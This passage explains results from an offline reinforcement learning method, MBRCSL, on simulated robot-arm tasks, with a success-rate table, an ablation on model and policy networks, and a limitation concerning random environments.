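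The other tests use a simulated robot arm. In PickPlace, the arm puts an object into a tray. In ClosedDrawer, it opens a drawer and takes out an object. In BlockedDrawer, it must first close another drawer that is in the way. Each recorded episode covers only one of the task's two phases, and the agent receives a reward only for completing the second. The table gives success rates, again over four runs.

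| Task | MBRCSL | CQL | Imitation of all episodes | COMBO | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.35 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| ClosedDrawer | 0.51 ± 0.12 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| BlockedDrawer | 0.68 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.23 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

MBRCSL had the highest average in every task, but on BlockedDrawer its lead over imitation was smaller than its own standard deviation. On PickPlace, CQL's standard deviation was larger than its average.

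MBRCSL also needs powerful networks for its simulations. For the robot tasks, Zhou and colleagues used a transformer as the model and a diffusion network, which can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state, as the behaviour policy. On PickPlace, the success rate fell to zero when they replaced the model with a set of simpler networks, and also when they replaced the behaviour policy with a simpler network or a transformer. The final policy's success rate rose with the number of successful simulated episodes collected, up to about 3,000, and then levelled off.

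Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem. Selecting simulated episodes by their returns could make the problem with luck worse, because a lucky episode with poor decisions can have a higher return than a typical episode with good decisions.
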